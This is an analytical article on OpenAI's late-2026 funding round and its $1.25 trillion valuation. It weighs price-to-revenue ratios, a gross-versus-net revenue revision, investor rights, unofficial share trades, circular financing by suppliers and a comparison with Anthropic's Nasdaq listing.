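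### From $1.5 trillion to $1.25 trillion

In September, OpenAI considered itself worth $1.5 trillion. It set out that month to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, according to Faisal's summary of a Financial Times report that cites six people familiar with the fundraising.

Both figures are OpenAI's asking prices, and no one is known to have bought at either. The investors' figure of $1.2 trillion was also not a sale price, but it came from potential buyers.

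Dina's *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (2026) reported that by 25 October OpenAI had lowered its valuation to $1.25 trillion but was still seeking up to $30 billion, with investors from the United Arab Emirates and the investment firm Coatue leading the round. Five days later, the Financial Times reported a smaller target of about $20 billion at the same valuation. EconoTimes' *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) noted that OpenAI had still not publicly confirmed the round.

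OpenAI first cut the price by about 11%, and then the amount it sought by a third. The second cut suggests that investors were not willing to put in $30 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI may instead have decided it needed less money, but that seems unlikely because it had more than $665 billion of chip and data centre commitments, a total Deutscher attributes to a July report by The Information.

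The press gave two explanations for the retreat. Bloomberg's sources linked it to a heavy fall in the shares of listed AI companies, according to 金融界's *消息称OpenAI完成110亿美元首期新融资 估值1.25万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting. The Financial Times' sources cited weak demand for the round itself, which would suggest doubts about OpenAI in particular. The two explanations are hard to separate because AI shares had fallen in early October on a report that OpenAI's revenue was lower than investors had believed.

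The final price was about 4% above the $1.2 trillion investors had offered and 17% below the $1.5 trillion OpenAI wanted. Existing shares were worth nearly 50% more than in March, not accounting for any new stock issued to employees.

### How much money has arrived

Investors wired about $11 billion to OpenAI on Friday 6 November, according to Bloomberg's sources. This was a first close, and the sources expected the rest within weeks, for a total of up to $20 billion. 金融界 lists Coatue and T. Rowe Price among those who paid first. SoftBank, Sequoia, Founders Fund, Andreessen Horowitz and a group of investors from the Emirates were also taking part. OpenAI declined to comment.

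On 12 November, 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) reproduced a post on X that credited CNBC with reporting that OpenAI had raised $15 billion. But on 1 December the Financial Times again put the amount secured at about $11 billion.

The $11 billion is the better-supported figure for money received. Bloomberg's sources described a transfer on a particular day, and the Financial Times gave the same amount more than three weeks later, although the two may have shared sources. CNBC's $15 billion could include $4 billion that investors had promised but not yet paid, or it could be a later total that the Financial Times missed. Until OpenAI or an investor publishes a number, $15 billion is best treated as a possible total of payments and promises.

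It is also unclear whether the $1.25 trillion includes the new money. Bloomberg's sources did not say whether the figure was pre-money or post-money. *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (Pritchard, 2026) explains "pre-money" alongside the figure, which hints that it excludes the new money, but this is weak evidence from a secondary report.

The answer makes little difference, since even a full $20 billion round is only 1.6% of $1.25 trillion.

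### A price without enough buyers

By 1 December OpenAI had extended the deadline for investors to commit. It had been working with banks to reach wealthy individuals again, after individuals put in more than $3 billion in March. But one financial adviser told the Financial Times that no wealthy client had shown interest, and described "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors. The round was also competing for money with the stock market listing of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which had raised more than $100 billion in November.

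Dina's sources had called the round an "opportunistic" bridge to the listing, which would mean OpenAI did not need the money. The extended deadline and the pressure on existing investors make that harder to believe.

An $11 billion first close fills 55% of a $20 billion round, and $15 billion would fill 75%. OpenAI kept its price and gave investors more time, whereas a seller on a stock exchange who cannot find enough buyers has to accept a lower price. Some investors agreed to invest at the $1.25 trillion valuation, but they were the most willing ones. Selling the whole $20 billion by the original deadline would probably have required a lower valuation, and nobody outside the negotiations knows how much lower.

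This price is also based on much less money than the March price. Investors paid $11 billion for about 0.9% of the company, whereas by October investors had probably paid $87 billion at the March price for more than 10%.

Existing shareholders have another reason to accept a high price. SoftBank revalues its OpenAI stake every quarter and records the change as a profit or loss. A rise in the valuation from $852 billion to $1.25 trillion adds about $50 billion to the paper value of a 13% stake, far more than SoftBank could lose by overpaying for a few billion dollars of new shares. The incentive is weaker for firms with smaller holdings, but every firm named in reports of the first close had taken part in earlier OpenAI deals. A purchase by an investor with no previous stake would be stronger evidence. The Emirati group may include such investors, but the reports do not name its members, and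 the Abu Dhabi fund MGX was already a shareholder.

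## How far the prices measure what OpenAI is worth

Between April 2023 and November 2026, OpenAI's headline valuation rose about 43-fold. Its annualized revenue (the revenue of a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year) rose about 250-fold. Buyers in 2026 therefore paid much less for each dollar of revenue than buyers in 2023.

### Price against revenue

| Date | Kind of deal | Headline valuation | Annualized revenue (date) | Ratio |
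|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Capped-profit units | $1 billion | Not known | – |
| 2021 | Tender offer | $14 billion or nearly $20 billion | Not known | – |
| Early 2023 | Tender offer | $27–29 billion | $0.2 billion (early 2023) | 135–145 |
| February 2024 | Tender offer | $80–86 billion | $2 billion (end of 2023) | 40–43 |
| October 2024 | Primary round | $157 billion | $3.6 billion (August 2024) | 44 |
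| March 2025 | Primary round | $300 billion | $6 billion (end of 2024) | 50 |
| October 2025 | Tender offer | $500 billion | $12 billion (July 2025) | 42 |
| March 2026 | Primary round | $852 billion | $24 billion (March 2026) | 36 |
| August 2026 | Buyback | $852 billion | $28–33 billion (mid-2026) | 26–30 |
| November 2026 | First close of a primary round | $1.25 trillion | $50 billion (September 2026) | 25 |

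None of these revenue figures comes from published, audited accounts. The New York Times reported in September 2024 that OpenAI had taken in $300 million that August, 1,700% more than at the start of 2023. Those numbers imply annual rates of $3.6 billion in August 2024 and about $200 million in early 2023. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, gave the year-end figures in a January 2026 post. She had earlier told CNBC that July 2025 was the company's first month with $1 billion in revenue. OpenAI reported revenue of $2 billion a month in its March 2026 funding announcement.

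The mid-2026 range is calculated from later growth rates. Wheatley (2026), in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*, reports that OpenAI told investors its annualized revenue had grown 77% during the third quarter, which implies about $28 billion at the end of June. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports 50% growth between the second and third quarters, which implies about $33 billion. Deutscher describes the 77% as growth over a full year. That is hard to believe, because it would put annualized revenue at $28 billion in September 2025, and Friar's figure for the end of that year was only a little over $20 billion.

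The ratio of valuation to revenue fell from about 140 in early 2023 to just over 40 a year later, then rose to 50 in March 2025. Part of that rise comes from using a revenue figure that was three months old. OpenAI's revenue was growing so fast that a March 2025 figure would give a ratio below 50. Since March 2025 the ratio has halved, as the valuation has risen about fourfold and revenue about eightfold, so revenue growth more than accounts for the higher price.

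A valuation also includes the company's cash. OpenAI had more than $130 billion in cash at the end of September, according to a Korean account of a Wall Street Journal report (박, 2026, *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*). Excluding that cash, the price buyers paid in November valued the business at about $1.12 trillion, or 22 times its annualized revenue.

### Growth of the company and gain per share

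The doubling time is a convenient way to compare price rises over periods of different lengths:

*doubling time = months elapsed ÷ log₂(later valuation ÷ earlier valuation)*

OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion in April 2023 to $1.25 trillion in November 2026, doubling 5.4 times in 43 months, or once every 8 months on average. The last step, from $852 billion to $1.25 trillion, took just over 7 months, a pace at which the valuation would double every 13 months.

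A shareholder's gain is smaller than the rise in the post-money valuation, because that valuation includes the cash raised in the round. Between October 2024 and March 2025, the post-money valuation rose from $157 billion to $300 billion, a factor of 1.9. The existing shares were valued at the pre-money figure of $260 billion, so each share's value rose by a factor of about 1.7.

The same method works for the whole series:

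| Step | Calculation | Gain per share |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 to March 2025 | $260 billion ÷ $157 billion | 1.66 |
| March 2025 to October 2025 | $500 billion ÷ $300 billion | 1.67 |
| October 2025 to February 2026 | $730 billion ÷ $500 billion | 1.46 |
| March 2026 to November 2026 | $1.25 trillion ÷ $852 billion | 1.47 |

The four steps multiply to 5.9, so stock bought for $100 in October 2024 would have been worth about $590 two years later, although the company's valuation had risen eightfold.

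Even $590 is probably too high, because the chain adjusts the share count only for new shares sold to investors, and OpenAI also pays employees in stock. If employee stock had increased the share count by 3% before each of the four later prices, the gain would be about 5.3 times instead of 5.9. Cancelling shares after a buyback would have the opposite effect, but the August buyback covered less than 1% of the company. The chain also spans the recapitalisation, when holders swapped capped claims for ordinary stock, so part of the gain came from better terms.

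### The revenue revision of October 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI told investors that its annualized revenue was about $68 billion. In September it gave prospective investors a figure of about $50 billion, which the Financial Times reported on 8 October. Shares in companies that depend on OpenAI's spending fell that day, with Oracle down 5.5% and the data centre operator CoreWeave down 8%.

The figure fell by $18 billion in a month because revenue was counted differently, not because OpenAI had lost sales. The higher figure was gross revenue, which counts everything customers pay for OpenAI's services, including through partners such as cloud providers. The lower one was net revenue, which for certain partner sales counts only OpenAI's share. Suppose a customer pays $100 through a cloud provider that keeps $20. A company reporting gross revenue records $100 of revenue and a $20 expense, while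 one reporting net revenue records $80 of revenue, so the profit is the same.

US accounting rules allow either method, depending mainly on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product, according to Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. Anthropic uses the gross method, and Mills's sources said OpenAI had prepared the higher figure because investors wanted a number they could compare with Anthropic's.

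A valuation of $1.25 trillion is about 18 times OpenAI's gross revenue and 25 times its net revenue. An investor who valued OpenAI at 18 times revenue, and believed that revenue was $68 billion, would have had to cut the valuation to about $920 billion after learning the net figure. OpenAI's asking price fell much less, from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. Investors may already have known about the difference between gross and net revenue, or may have based the price on expected growth rather than current sales.

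The revision probably damaged trust more than the valuation. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that investors complained to the Financial Times about how little they could see of OpenAI's finances. The annualized revenue figure is also partly a forecast, because OpenAI adds revenue from active subscriptions to a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year, based on their recent usage.

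### Whether investors' protections inflate the figure

The finance professors Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev measured how far special rights distort start-up valuations in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020). Suppose an investor pays $100 million for 10% of a company and has the right to get that money back before other shareholders are paid. The headline valuation is $1 billion. If someone later buys the company for $400 million, the investor takes $100 million instead of $40 million, and everyone else shares the remaining $300 million. The investor's shares are therefore worth more than the others.

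Gornall and Strebulaev studied 135 US start-ups with reported valuations above $1 billion. They took the rights of each class of share from legal filings and modelled what each class would receive across a range of possible sales and stock market listings. They used this to find the total company value at which the newest shares were worth what investors had paid. Reported valuations were on average 48% above that value, which was less than $1 billion for 65 of the 135 companies.

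The 48% average overstatement can't be applied directly to OpenAI, where it would reduce the $1.25 trillion valuation to about $845 billion. Much of that overstatement came from strong investor rights, such as a guaranteed return at a listing or priority over all other investors. The best documented right in OpenAI's recent rounds is SoftBank's 1x liquidation preference from 2025, which disappears if OpenAI lists. It helps SoftBank only if someone buys the whole company for less than the valuation at which SoftBank invested, and few buyers could afford OpenAI even at half its price.

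SoftBank's purchases also suggest that it put little value on the preference. In mid-2025 it bought employees' stock, which had no such protection, at the same $300 billion valuation as its protected stake. The study is more relevant to the October 2024 round, in which investors reportedly could ask for their money back if OpenAI failed to restructure. The size of the effect in the 2026 rounds is uncertain because nobody has published the full terms.

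### Unofficial trades and investors' accounts

Some OpenAI stock is traded outside the sales the company organises. Brokers match holders with buyers, or a fund that owns shares sells interests in itself. OpenAI's stock carries transfer restrictions, and in August 2025 the company warned that it would not recognise sales made without its written consent. A buyer may therefore pay less because the purchase could be void, or more because they have no other way to invest. Either would change the price even if OpenAI's prospects stayed the same.

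Employees have little need to sell OpenAI shares on the unofficial market. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI had completed at least eight share sales in five years, which paid employees more than $9 billion. Unofficial trading is therefore thin, and a few sellers can move prices. It can still show weak demand early. Bloomberg reported in April 2026, soon after the $852 billion round closed, that the broker Next Round Capital could not find buyers for about $600 million of OpenAI stock.

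SoftBank and investment funds usually start from the latest deal when they value their unlisted holdings, so their accounts are only a limited check on its price. At the end of 2025 SoftBank had invested $34.6 billion in OpenAI and reported a total gain of $19.8 billion, so it valued its stake of about 11% at $54.4 billion. That implies about $495 billion for the whole company, almost exactly the valuation at which employees had sold shares in October. Accounts that match the last deal add no new evidence, though a valuation well below it would be informative.

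### Anthropic's listing as a comparison

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sells products similar to OpenAI's to similar customers, so its share price is the closest thing to a public market test of OpenAI's valuation.

The listing price of $83 a share valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*. The next day's reports gave a lower valuation, even though the share price had risen. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, reported a valuation of $1.3 trillion at the closing price of $97. The valuations differ because they count different numbers of shares. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) describes the $1.5 trillion as a fully diluted valuation, which includes shares the company has yet to issue to holders of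 options and similar rights. That valuation implies about 18 billion shares, whereas the first-day figure implies about 13 billion.

Private valuations such as OpenAI's normally use the fuller share count, so $1.5 trillion is the figure to compare with OpenAI's $1.25 trillion. On that count, Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day. 凤凰网's *Anthropic首日大涨17%，市值1.27万亿美元* (2026) appears to mix the two counts, since it reports a market value above $2 trillion when the shares briefly reached $115.10 but only $1.27 trillion at the close of $97.17.

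Reports also differ on how much Anthropic raised. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) gives the common figure of $81 billion, which is 980 million shares at $83 each. That figure leaves out another 147 million shares that the banks running the sale had an option to buy, and includes nearly $2 billion that went to existing shareholders. In its closing announcement, Anthropic (2026) put the full offering at $93.5 billion, of which the company received $91.6 billion. Seven chip and cloud companies paid another $26 billion in a private sale, which brought Anthropic's proceeds to $117.6 billion before fees.

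CNBC reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue, counted by the gross method, had reached $65 billion in July. Anthropic's listing price was therefore about 23 times its gross revenue, compared with 18 times for OpenAI in November. OpenAI looks cheaper on these figures, but Anthropic's ratio in November was probably lower than 23 because its revenue was growing quickly, with third-quarter revenue about 12 times that of a year earlier.

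Anthropic's listing is evidence that investors will pay more than $1 trillion for a leading AI company. More than half of the institutions that applied for shares received none, according to 凤凰网, while OpenAI was still looking for buyers. But Anthropic's share price also shows how imprecise such a valuation is. It fell to $73.85 the following week and closed at $106.45 on 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). On the fuller share count, Anthropic's valuation rose from about $1.3 trillion to $1.9 trillion within days. OpenAI's valuation stayed at $1.25 trillion throughout because nobody was trading its shares at a new price.

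### Investors that sell to OpenAI

Amazon and Nvidia, which sell computing power or chips to OpenAI, promised $80 billion of the $122 billion in OpenAI's March 2026 round. Critics call such deals circular financing because part of the investment returns to the investor as sales.

An investor that also sells to OpenAI can accept a valuation that other investors would refuse. Suppose a chip company invests $10 billion and OpenAI spends all of it on that company's chips, which cost $5 billion to make. The company's $5 billion profit on the chips reduces the net cost of its OpenAI shares to $5 billion, so it comes out ahead even if the shares are worth only $6 billion.

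This argument depends on whether the investment brought in extra orders. If OpenAI would have bought the same chips anyway, the profit on them is no reason to overpay for its shares. OpenAI needs so much computing that much of the spending would probably have happened without the investment. But OpenAI can choose among suppliers, and Amazon signed cloud agreements with OpenAI on the day Amazon invested.

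The March round only partly supports the argument, made by defenders of the price, that financial investors paid the same. SoftBank committed $30 billion, but it is also OpenAI's partner in the Stargate data centre project. The remaining $12 billion included money from Microsoft, another supplier. Investors with no such business ties therefore provided less than a tenth of the round, at a price that larger investors may have negotiated.

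The autumn round is better evidence for the defenders. Coatue and T. Rowe Price were reportedly among the first to invest at a $1.25 trillion valuation, and neither sells chips or computing, so suppliers' motives can't explain their investment. The evidence is stronger still for Anthropic, whose suppliers paid the same $83 a share as the public, who bought more than three times as much stock.

### Growth against losses

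The case for $1.25 trillion rests mainly on growth since June. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said sales had slowed in the first half of 2026 and picked up after the company launched its GPT-5.6 Sol model, according to Deutscher. Annualized revenue from business customers grew 107% in the third quarter, according to Wheatley, and businesses now provide most of OpenAI's sales. Advertising in ChatGPT, a newer source of income, had reached $3 billion a year.

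OpenAI's costs are the first argument against its valuation. The company made an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the third quarter, according to Landymore. Even at September's pace, a quarter's revenue would be about $12.5 billion, so OpenAI was spending more than $2 for every dollar it earned. Its $130 billion in cash would cover losses of that size for more than two years, but its commitments for chips and data centres are far larger. 박 puts them at about $750 billion by the end of the decade, or 15 years of revenue at the current rate. The figure reported in July was $665 billion or more.

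Growth has also stalled since the autumn price was agreed. Annualized revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly 20% below OpenAI's internal forecast, so the forecast must have been a little over $60 billion. The Wall Street Journal's sources blamed a disappointing launch of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model. Two months is too short a period to establish a trend, but investors who paid on 6 November may have expected the ratio to fall to about 20 by the end of the year.

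How much OpenAI must grow to justify the price depends on the return investors want. If they want 15% a year for five years, OpenAI would have to be worth about $2.5 trillion in late 2031, not counting any new shares it sells before then. If the stock market valued it at ten times revenue, it would need revenue of $250 billion a year, five times its revenue in November 2026. Revenue would have to grow 38% a year, which is much slower than OpenAI has grown so far but much faster than it grew in October and November.
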